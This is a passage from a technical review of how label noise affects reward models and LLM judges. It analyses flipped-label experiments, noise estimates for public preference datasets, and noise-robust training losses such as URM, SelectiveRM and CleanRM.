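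GPT-4o rewrote a person's statement in two ways. The "match" kept the opinion but changed the wording, and the "distractor" kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion. The label marks the match as closer to the original. As with other constructed pairs, the label can be wrong, for instance if GPT-4o fails to reverse the opinion.

Blair and colleagues trained on 750 of these triplets and swapped the match and distractor in a random share of them. They tested the models on real votes and ratings from 11 online discussions, and on 875 difficult triplets that GPT-4o generated. The last column, calculated from their results, compares each model with the untrained one.

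| Triplets reversed | Real preferences | Difficult triplets | Gain on difficult triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 80.0% | +31.7 points |
| 10% | 68.5% | 77.1% | +28.8 |
| 30% | 67.8% | 64.1% | +15.8 |
| 50% | 65.6% | 48.6% | +0.3 |
| 70% | 63.3% | 34.6% | −13.7 |
| 90% | 61.2% | 17.3% | −31.0 |
| Untrained | 65.2% | 48.3% | |

The gains and losses are nearly symmetrical around 50% reversals, as expected from the flip formula. The factor 1 − 2e is 0.4 at 30% reversals and −0.4 at 70%, so training at 70% teaches the wrong preference about as strongly as training at 30% teaches the right one.

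Reversing 30% of the labels lowered accuracy on real preferences by only 0.8 points, but it lowered accuracy on the difficult triplets by 15.9. Training on the original labels had improved accuracy on real preferences by just 3.4 points, so the noise removed about a quarter of that gain. A small drop can mean that a model tolerated the noise well or that it had learned little from the original labels.

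### Judges that write reasoning

For a judge trained with GRPO, the method used for J1, the same factor of 1 − 2e applies to the rewards. When four of five judgments on a pair are right, each right judgment has an advantage of +0.5 if the label is correct and −0.5 if it is reversed. If a share e of the labels is reversed, the average advantage of a right judgment is

(1 − e)·0.5 − e·0.5 = 0.5·(1 − 2e).

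At 30% flips, the average push toward correct judgments is 40% of its normal strength. At 50%, it is zero.

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report in *PaTaRM* that their judge did better than this would suggest. The judge writes its own grading criteria and scores each answer separately. During training, it judges both answers in a pair several times. Training rewards a judgment of the chosen answer if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a judgment of the rejected answer if its score is below the chosen answer's average.

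PaTaRM reached a higher peak on RewardBench with 10–20% of the labels flipped than with the original labels. With 50% flipped, its accuracy dropped and then recovered, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels fell to chance.

Jian and colleagues attribute the gain at 10–20% noise to the noise disrupting superficial patterns that the judge would otherwise rely on. This is possible, but the similar gain they found with a standard judge, which compares two answers directly, was very small.

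| Flip rate | Before training | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The judge with 20% flips learned more slowly, which a weaker training signal would explain, but it reached almost exactly the same peak, 87.2%. It finished 0.7 points ahead only because the other judge had slipped slightly from its best score, so these results show that the judge tolerated 20% flips, not that it benefited from them.

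### What can survive 50% flips

When 50% of labels are flipped, p′ is one half for every pair, so a label is equally likely to mark the first answer as better whether that answer is excellent or terrible. Such labels carry no information about the true preference, so more data, more judgments per pair or a better training method can't recover it.

Jian and colleagues attribute PaTaRM's recovery partly to averaging over several judgments, which they compare to voting, and partly to what the model had learned before this stage. Only that earlier learning can supply information about which answer is better. The 8B version of PaTaRM already scored 78.3% on RewardBench before reinforcement learning, so a judge could stay far above chance by retaining that ability.

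The reward rule may even have strengthened the judge's existing preferences. In one version, a judgment earns 1.2 if its score beats the other answer's average by up to two points, and 1.4 if it beats it by more. Suppose every judgment scores answer A above answer B's average. If the label favors A, the judgments with the largest lead earn more, so training widens the gap. If the label favors B, every judgment of A earns nothing, so each has an advantage of zero and training changes nothing. The same applies to judgments of B. Random labels would then reinforce the judge's preferences, whether right or wrong. Jian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

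PaTaRM's training also penalizes badly formatted output, regardless of the preference label. Learning to produce valid scores could improve its accuracy without teaching it anything about preferences.

Random labels don't favor wrong verdicts over right ones, so they don't by themselves explain why the standard judge collapsed. It may have drifted toward always choosing the answer in the same position. A judge that always picks the first answer would score about 50%, and it would stay there because identical verdicts earn identical rewards and produce no training signal. PaTaRM can't develop this bias because it scores each answer separately. Checking how often the standard judge picked each position would test this explanation.

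### Counterfactual pairs for small judges

Flipping labels at random shows how a judge responds to wrong labels, but not how many a construction method produces. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check the labels before training. The judge, based on Qwen3-8B, decides whether a single answer meets a criterion, such as being correct or not helping with a crime.

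For each labeled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second answer to the same question, meant to have the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two answers in both orders. A pair enters the training data only if both verdicts match the intended label. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The judge trains on these pairs and the original single answers.

The size of the training sets implies that 85–99% of the original answers led to an accepted pair, depending on the criterion. This range doesn't measure how many labels are correct or how often a single attempt succeeds. If DeepSeek-V3.2 always fails on a question and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly accepts 10% of the failures, a bad pair has a 41% chance of being accepted within five attempts. As with rejection sampling in the Self-Taught Evaluator, extra attempts keep more difficult items in the training set but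 also give errors more chances to pass.

Their printed example shows how an ambiguous pair could survive. The question is how to pickpocket a stranger. According to the original answer, you must be in the same room, within 10 feet, and the person must not be looking. The source dataset labels this answer unsafe, though it reads more like the rules of a video game than criminal advice. The second answer is a refusal, which a judge selecting for safety would reasonably choose even if the original answer is also harmless.

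Labels for another criterion, whether a text seems to be written by AI, come from a majority vote of five language models. About 99% of these items produced an accepted pair, but GPT-5.6 scored only 35.9%, averaged across the two labels. The acceptance rate may be high because the models that made and checked the labels agree with each other, rather than because other judges share their definition.

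The finished judge scored 90.4% on average across six criteria, compared with 87.9% when trained only on single answers. This is good evidence that the pairs are useful overall, but it doesn't measure their noise rate. Training without the DeepSeek-R1 check would show how much the filtering contributes, and reversing the labels on a known share of the accepted pairs would show how much noise the method can absorb.

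### When a policy is optimized against a noisy reward model

Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't measure what happens when another model, the policy, learns to maximize the reward. The policy produces new answers and learns to favor those with the highest scores, including answers whose scores are too high.

The harm here comes from errors that change which answers score highest, not from smaller margins by themselves. If random flips multiplied every score by 0.4, the same answer out of 64 would still score highest. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes moving too far from the starting model. Smaller scores make that penalty relatively stronger, but a developer can reduce it to compensate.

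Wu tested this by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. The model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. As the flip rate rose to 50%, their improvement over a random answer shrank from 0.335 points on that model's scale to effectively zero.

This comparison favors the model trained on the original labels, because that model grades its own selections. Wu also points out that every reward model, even the one trained with 50% flips, gave higher scores as the number of candidates grew. That would happen with random scores too, since the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of two. It is still a useful warning that developers can't tell from a rising reward whether the answers are improving.

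Optimizing harder can eventually make answers worse even as the reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimization. In simulations with language models in place of human annotators, the amount of label noise determined whether this happened. Answers kept improving with further optimization when the labels were consistent, coming from a single GPT-4 prompt. When the labels came from a varied group of simulated annotators and some were randomly flipped, answers improved at first and then got worse, as they did with human labels. Random flips alone seemed enough to cause the decline, although it was strongest when the annotators also varied.

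As part of those simulations, people also judged chat models' answers and found that training on the consistent labels improved them, while training on the noisy labels did not. A flip rate that barely affects a reward model's accuracy may therefore still limit how far a developer can safely optimize against that model.

### Why construction errors can be worse than random flips

Random flips tend to cancel out over many pairs, but construction errors can be concentrated in one kind of pair, as in the earlier arithmetic example. The flip formula then applies to that group separately, and 1 − 2e is negative when more than half of the group's labels are reversed.

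Held-out constructed pairs won't expose the problem because they contain the same errors. Suppose 10% of pairs are reversed, all of them in a recognizable group. A judge that is always right agrees with 90% of the held-out labels, while one that has learned the errors agrees with 100%, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring judge picks the wrong one. If the flips were random, neither judge could predict them, and neither would score above 90% on average.

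Random flips can also overstate the damage from noise in synthetic pairs. The audits of edited stories and damaged videos suggested that many failed constructions produce ambiguous pairs rather than reversed ones. A forced-choice audit counts about half of these ambiguous pairs as noise, even though they have no clear preference to mislabel. Random flips at the same rate would reverse some clear preferences. Ambiguous pairs do more harm if their labels consistently follow an irrelevant feature, such as length.

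Wu's experiment with targeted flips comes close to a direct comparison, because all the models had 30% of their labels reversed, but on different pairs. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins changed 23% of DeBERTa's rankings, about the same as the 20.4% that random flips changed.

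Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that noise on close pairs was no worse than random noise, but their noise never made a label more likely to be wrong than right. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, so the model learned the opposite preference for that group.

This doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little harm, since Wu reversed all of those labels too. The result is surprising because wrong labels produce the largest gradients on such pairs. Wu's result for small margins also seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who improved the 20% of Anthropic's pairs with the lowest margins by reversing their labels. Many of those margins were negative. The two results would be compatible if Wu ranked pairs by the size of the margin and ignored its sign, but Wu doesn't specify this. The experiment is good evidence that it matters which pairs are mislabeled,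 but it doesn't show that every systematic error is worse than random noise.

RankJudge's training test can't settle the question either, because its hard and easy pairs differed in more than their noise rates.

Blair and colleagues trained a model on triplets that were poorly constructed but whose labels were meant to be correct. The match had nearly the same wording as the original statement, while the distractor had different wording as well as the opposite opinion, so a model could predict every label from the wording alone. Training on these triplets gave 64.3% accuracy on real preferences, below the untrained model's 65.2%. Training on the usual triplets with half the labels reversed at random gave 65.6%.

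Training on the easily predictable triplets gave a score of 71.1% on the difficult ones, where similar wording points to the wrong answer. This was worse than training on the usual triplets with 10% of labels reversed (77.1%) but better than with 30% reversed (64.1%). The shortcut was therefore not equivalent to any single rate of random flips, and a test for wrong labels would not have found it.

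## Estimating and correcting noise in public preference datasets

Nobody knows how many labels in a public preference dataset are wrong, unlike in an experiment where the researchers flip the labels themselves. Having people recheck hundreds of thousands of labels would cost too much, so researchers use other models to estimate the noise. Pan and colleagues, who propose a training method called SelectiveRM, ran the open-source tool Cleanlab on five datasets.

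| Dataset | Who labeled it | Labels | Flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's conversations) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The way Cleanlab works suggests that the last figure, 47.77% for SHP, should not be read as a rate of random flips. If it were, a model would learn only as much from about 500 pairs as from one clean pair, and SHP would be almost useless.

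### How Cleanlab flags a label

Cleanlab uses a method called confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. A model trained on other parts of the data first predicts each label, so it can't have memorized the answer. Cleanlab then sets each class's threshold to the average probability the model gives that class among the items labeled with it. If answers labeled "good" have an average probability of 0.9 of being good, an answer labeled "bad" counts as suspect when the model gives it at least a 0.9 chance of being good. Items that reach neither threshold aren't counted. By default, the tool scales these counts up to the whole dataset and flags that many labels, starting with the ones that disagree most strongly with the model's predictions.

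The thresholds adapt to the model's confidence, which makes them unreliable when the model can't predict the labels. Its predictions then scatter around the same average for both classes, so about half the "bad" answers are above the threshold for "good", and about half the "good" ones are above the threshold for "bad". Cleanlab will flag roughly 50% of the labels, whether they are random or depend on information the model doesn't have. SHP's figure is close to that ceiling.

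The information missing from the model's input may simply be the other answer. SelectiveRM's reward model learns from labels on single answers, and the 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs that Wu used, so each pair probably became two items, a chosen answer labeled 1 and a rejected answer labeled 0. An excellent answer would then be labeled 0 if it lost to a slightly better one, and a poor answer would be labeled 1 if it beat a worse one.

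Suppose, for example, that every label is correct, the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same quality distribution, and the model ranks every answer correctly. An answer that is better than 80% of the others then has an 80% chance of being chosen. If the model predicts "chosen" for the top half of answers, its predictions disagree with 25% of the labels. Cleanlab's thresholds would both be two-thirds, and it would estimate that about 17% of the labels are wrong, although none of them are.

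In the three datasets with low rates, each label describes one answer rather than comparing two. Pan and colleagues made these labels by splitting a score, such as the answer's helpfulness or the severity of its harm, into high and low. Such labels are easier to predict because they don't depend on a second answer.

A low rate doesn't prove the labels are right, either. If the language model that scored UltraFeedback consistently overrated long answers, another model could learn to predict the mistake, and Cleanlab would not flag it. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low rates as a reason to treat the original labels of these three datasets as correct in their experiments.

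### Rechecking five datasets with a reward model

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the pairs intact, scored both answers in each pair with FsfairX, an 8B reward model, and counted how often the rejected answer scored higher.

| Dataset | Size | Where the preferences come from | FsfairX disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | A mixture of more than seven sources | 20–30% |
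| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | A mixture of open datasets, filtered by score | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's scores | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Human ratings | 20–30% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs planted in working code | Lower |

This is raw disagreement, as in a human audit, so it includes FsfairX's own mistakes. If FsfairX is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent of the label errors, 20–30% disagreement implies a noise rate of 0–17%. Independence is doubtful for UltraFeedback, because FsfairX trained partly on that dataset and may have learned some of its label errors, in which case the true rate could be higher.

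The two noise estimates for UltraFeedback, 6.09% from Cleanlab and 20–30% from FsfairX, are compatible because they concern different labels. Two answers can both be correctly labeled as high-scoring and still be ranked in the wrong order.

Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous pairs. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers the same score, which left the choice between them arbitrary. For HelpSteer2, Djuhera and colleagues built the pairs themselves by averaging the annotators' ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A less helpful answer can therefore win by being longer and more complex, which is a fault of the averaging rule, not the annotators.

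Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork, and found a similar distribution of margins. This supports the estimated overall noise rate, but two models can produce similar distributions even if their scores contradict the labels on different pairs.

Removing the pairs in HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, that FsfairX contradicted raised the averages on two groups of benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.5 points for both models tested, a gain that could be chance. Djuhera and colleagues also used agreement with FsfairX, along with filters for prompt quality and difficulty, to build a new mixture, UltraMix. Its first version improved on TuluDPO by only 0.2 points with a Llama model and 0.9 with a Qwen model. Adding back 20,000 pairs, mostly math and code, raised the scores by another 1.9 and 1.6 points. The choice of tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than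 the removal of suspect labels.

### Code-Preference-Pairs

The dataset with the least disagreement is Code-Preference-Pairs, which the developer Vezora released in 2024. Each chosen answer is working code with comments that explain it, and the rejected answer is a version with deliberately planted bugs and nothing to point them out.

Djuhera and colleagues suggest that people and reward models can easily spot missing features and syntax errors. But they also found pairs in which the two programs do the same thing, and only the chosen one has extra comments. The planted bug is missing from these pairs, so the code's function doesn't determine which program is better. A reward model that scores commented code higher will still agree with the label, so high agreement is weak evidence that the bugs are there.

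Comments can also reveal the label when the bug is real, as bullet points can in size-labeled pairs. A judge might then learn to look for comments instead of bugs.

Ballı's text comparison would miss these failures because the two texts differ. A better check would strip the comments from both programs before comparing them, then run both on a set of tests, which the chosen program should pass and the rejected one should fail. This needs no human labels, although a weak set of tests could miss a subtle bug.

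Training on the pairs with DPO raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 57.9% to 70.7%, and the Qwen model's from 72.7% to 84.5%. None of the other four datasets did as well. These gains suggest that many of the pairs carry information about working code, but we can't tell from them how many bugs are missing. Llama's score on a set of science questions also fell from 55.0% to 45.1%.

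### A loss that allows for wrong labels

Instead of searching for the wrong labels, a developer can change the training loss to allow for them. Write L(chosen, rejected) for the usual loss, −log σ(margin), and L(rejected, chosen) for the loss with the label reversed. If a share e of the labels is randomly flipped, the robust loss is

((1 − e)·L(chosen, rejected) − e·L(rejected, chosen))/(1 − 2e).

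Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed this form for DPO in 2024. Compared with the usual loss, it is higher when the model contradicts a label and lower when the model agrees, in proportions that cancel the effect of flipped labels on average.

Suppose a reward model scores the better answer two points higher, and 20% of labels are wrong.

| | Usual loss | Robust loss with e = 20% |
|---|---|---|
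| Label is correct | 0.13 | −0.54 |
| Label is wrong | 2.13 | 2.79 |
| Average, 80% correct and 20% wrong | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The robust average of 0.13 equals the usual loss on clean labels, and the two are equal for any margin. The terms with the reversed loss cancel. Correct labels contribute (1 − e)² of the true loss and wrong labels subtract e² of it, which leaves 1 − 2e of the true loss. Dividing by 1 − 2e then gives the true loss.

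This works only if e is right. The next table shows the probability the model is trained toward when the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes a different one. It covers two pairs, one where people prefer the better answer 70% of the time and one where they prefer it 90%.

| Assumed e | Target for the 70% pair | Target for the 90% pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (usual loss) | 62% | 74% |
| 10% | 65% | 80% |
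| 20% | 70% | 90% |
| 30% | 80% | 110% |
| 40% | 110% | 170% |

Assuming too little noise leaves the model underconfident, while assuming too much makes it overconfident. Once the target passes 100%, no margin is large enough to reach it, so training keeps widening the margin. The model would still rank both pairs correctly if it learned these targets perfectly, but margins that keep growing can make training unstable.

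Even when e is exact, a model that trains for long enough can keep lowering the loss by memorizing every label, including the wrong ones. The guarantee concerns the average over many labels, but each pair usually has just one. With e = 20%, every extra point of margin in the label's direction lowers the loss on that pair by at least a third of a point, however large the margin already is.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* proposes an alternative called the unbiased reward model (URM) loss. With a = e/(1 − e), it is

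−log((exp(margin) + a)/(exp(margin) + 1)).

Apart from a constant, this is the usual loss applied to the predicted probability of the noisy label. In practice, URM largely ignores labels that the model strongly contradicts, which helps if the model is right and slows learning if it is wrong. For example, if the model prefers the better answer by two points and the label is wrong, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.88 under the usual loss, 1.21 under the robust loss and 0.23 under URM.

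The paper tested all three losses on public datasets without adding noise. Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared that answer with an ordinary one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the picked answer won.

| Data and base model | Usual loss | Robust loss | URM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness), Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness), Qwen-3-1.7B | 63.4 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
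| Reddit summaries, Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 | 77.3 | 82.8 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen-3-1.7B | 81.3 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 63.6 | 72.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen-3-8B | 54.3 | 63.9 | 64.6 |

The robust loss beat the usual one in only two of six cases. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in the first four cases, it did better in three of them. It seems to help more when the noise is heavy and random, as its formula assumes. The paper attributes the robust loss's poor results to the need for a precise e, but the researchers tuned each method's settings, so the runaway margins may also have contributed.

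URM did better than the usual loss every time. The paper also proves that URM tolerates an assumed e that is too high. But the proof assumes every pair has one certain winner. On a pair where people split 70 to 30, a high e still pushes the model toward certainty.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

SelectiveRM removes suspect labels during training. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. One collection holds the answers with their labels, and the other holds the same answers with the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching answer i's label to the prediction for answer j is

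‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where z is a numerical representation of an answer's meaning, r the label, r̂ the prediction and ℓ the loss between them. A match is cheap if the two answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label to a model prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the labels, leaves out those that match worst, and trains the model on the rest. It repeats the matching as the predictions change. Suppose ten similar answers explain how to reset a router, and nine have the label "good" and one "bad". Once the model predicts "good" for all ten, the "bad" label has no close match among the predictions for similar answers, so with κ = 0.9 SelectiveRM leaves it out.

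Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimated noise rate. On SHP, that rule would discard nearly half the labels, including many that are probably right.

They tested SelectiveRM by flipping 20% of the labels in the three datasets with low Cleanlab rates. They measured R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain, where zero is no better than always predicting the average. R² rose from 0.087 with plain training to 0.308 with SelectiveRM on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

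More than four-fifths of each gain remained when the cost depended only on the loss and not on meaning. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, which is close to ordinary filtering by loss.

The method could backfire on constructed pairs. When a developer plants one error in a good answer, the two answers are nearly identical but deliberately have opposite labels. SelectiveRM relies on similar answers having similar labels, so it may discard the correct label on the flawed one. It also cannot correct errors that are consistent within a group. If nine of the ten router answers have the wrong label, the tenth will look like the mistake. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise resembling a real pattern could defeat the method.

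### Using a few clean labels

Consistent errors are easier to find with some labels that are known to be right. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, set aside 5% of the training labels as clean and used them to estimate a separate error rate for every answer. A small network predicts two numbers for each answer: μ, the chance that a truly positive label was recorded as negative, and ν, the chance of the opposite error. The method then converts each recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the true one,

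(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

With μ = ν = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. Neither is a possible label, but when the true label is 1, they average to 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. CleanRM adjusts μ and ν until these estimates match the clean labels on similar answers, again using optimal transport. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss, which reduces to the robust loss above when μ and ν both equal e.

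For this test, the researchers made flips likelier on some answers than on others. All the values are R².

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best rival that uses clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
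| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

When CleanRM used a single error rate for all answers, it lost 46% to 75% of its advantage over plain training, depending on the dataset. Some loss is expected because the noise was designed to vary. Plain training and SelectiveRM had no clean labels, so the fairest comparison is with TrainRef, which CleanRM beat by a modest margin. In the same test, SelectiveRM had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on HelpSteer (0.119 against 0.163) and UltraFeedback (0.161 against 0.204).

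Replacing the corrected loss with a forward correction, the approach behind URM, lowered R² from 0.343 to 0.232 on HelpSteer and also reduced performance on the other two datasets. In the earlier comparison, by contrast, URM beat the robust loss. CleanRM used a separate error rate for each answer and trained only a small network on top of a fixed language model, which may have limited the memorization that the robust loss encourages.

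The better reward models also produced safer chat models. DeepSeek-V3 judged the chat models' responses to a set of harmful requests after reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B. It rated 79.4% of responses safe with CleanRM, 72.7% with SelectiveRM and 66.5% with plain training.

The experiment's main weakness is that the "clean" labels are just the datasets' original labels before the researchers added noise. If GPT-4 made systematic mistakes in UltraFeedback, those mistakes are in the clean 5% and in the test set too. The experiment shows that CleanRM can undo injected errors, but not that it can find errors already in the datasets. The reward models also started from FsfairX, which had already been trained on UltraFeedback.

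People would have to supply the clean labels. If the training sets were as large as those in the Cleanlab table, labeling 5% would mean about 1,400 answers for HelpSteer and 4,900 for UltraFeedback, far more than the 96 to 150 items in several of the human audits. Fewer may be enough, since CleanRM kept an R² above 0.47 on UltraFeedback with a fifth of its clean labels, or about 1,000 answers.

### Weighting pairs by reliability

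A gentler approach keeps every pair but gives less weight to those that seem unreliable. In a 2026 test on six preference datasets, such weighting had effects equivalent to zero or made results worse. The test covered only reliability weights, so it doesn't rule out gains from a corrected loss, which can partly reverse a label's influence. It challenges SelectiveRM more directly, since leaving out a label amounts to giving it zero weight.

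We would expect a null result if the noise is spread fairly evenly. Suppose half the pairs have 10% random flips and the other half 30%. Even with perfect knowledge of these rates, the best weights would help only as much as adding about 11% more pairs. In Wu's experiment, each halving of the effective data lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, so 11% more would add roughly 0.2 points. Imperfect weights could easily cancel that gain by down-weighting hard pairs with correct labels.

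Weighting helps more when the errors are concentrated. If 80% of the pairs have 5% noise and the other 20% have 80% noise, the overall rate is still 20%, but dropping the bad group helps as much as collecting 80% more pairs at that overall rate. By the same rule of thumb, that would add about 1.3 points. The bad group is hard to identify, though, because a model trained on those labels may have learned to reproduce their errors.
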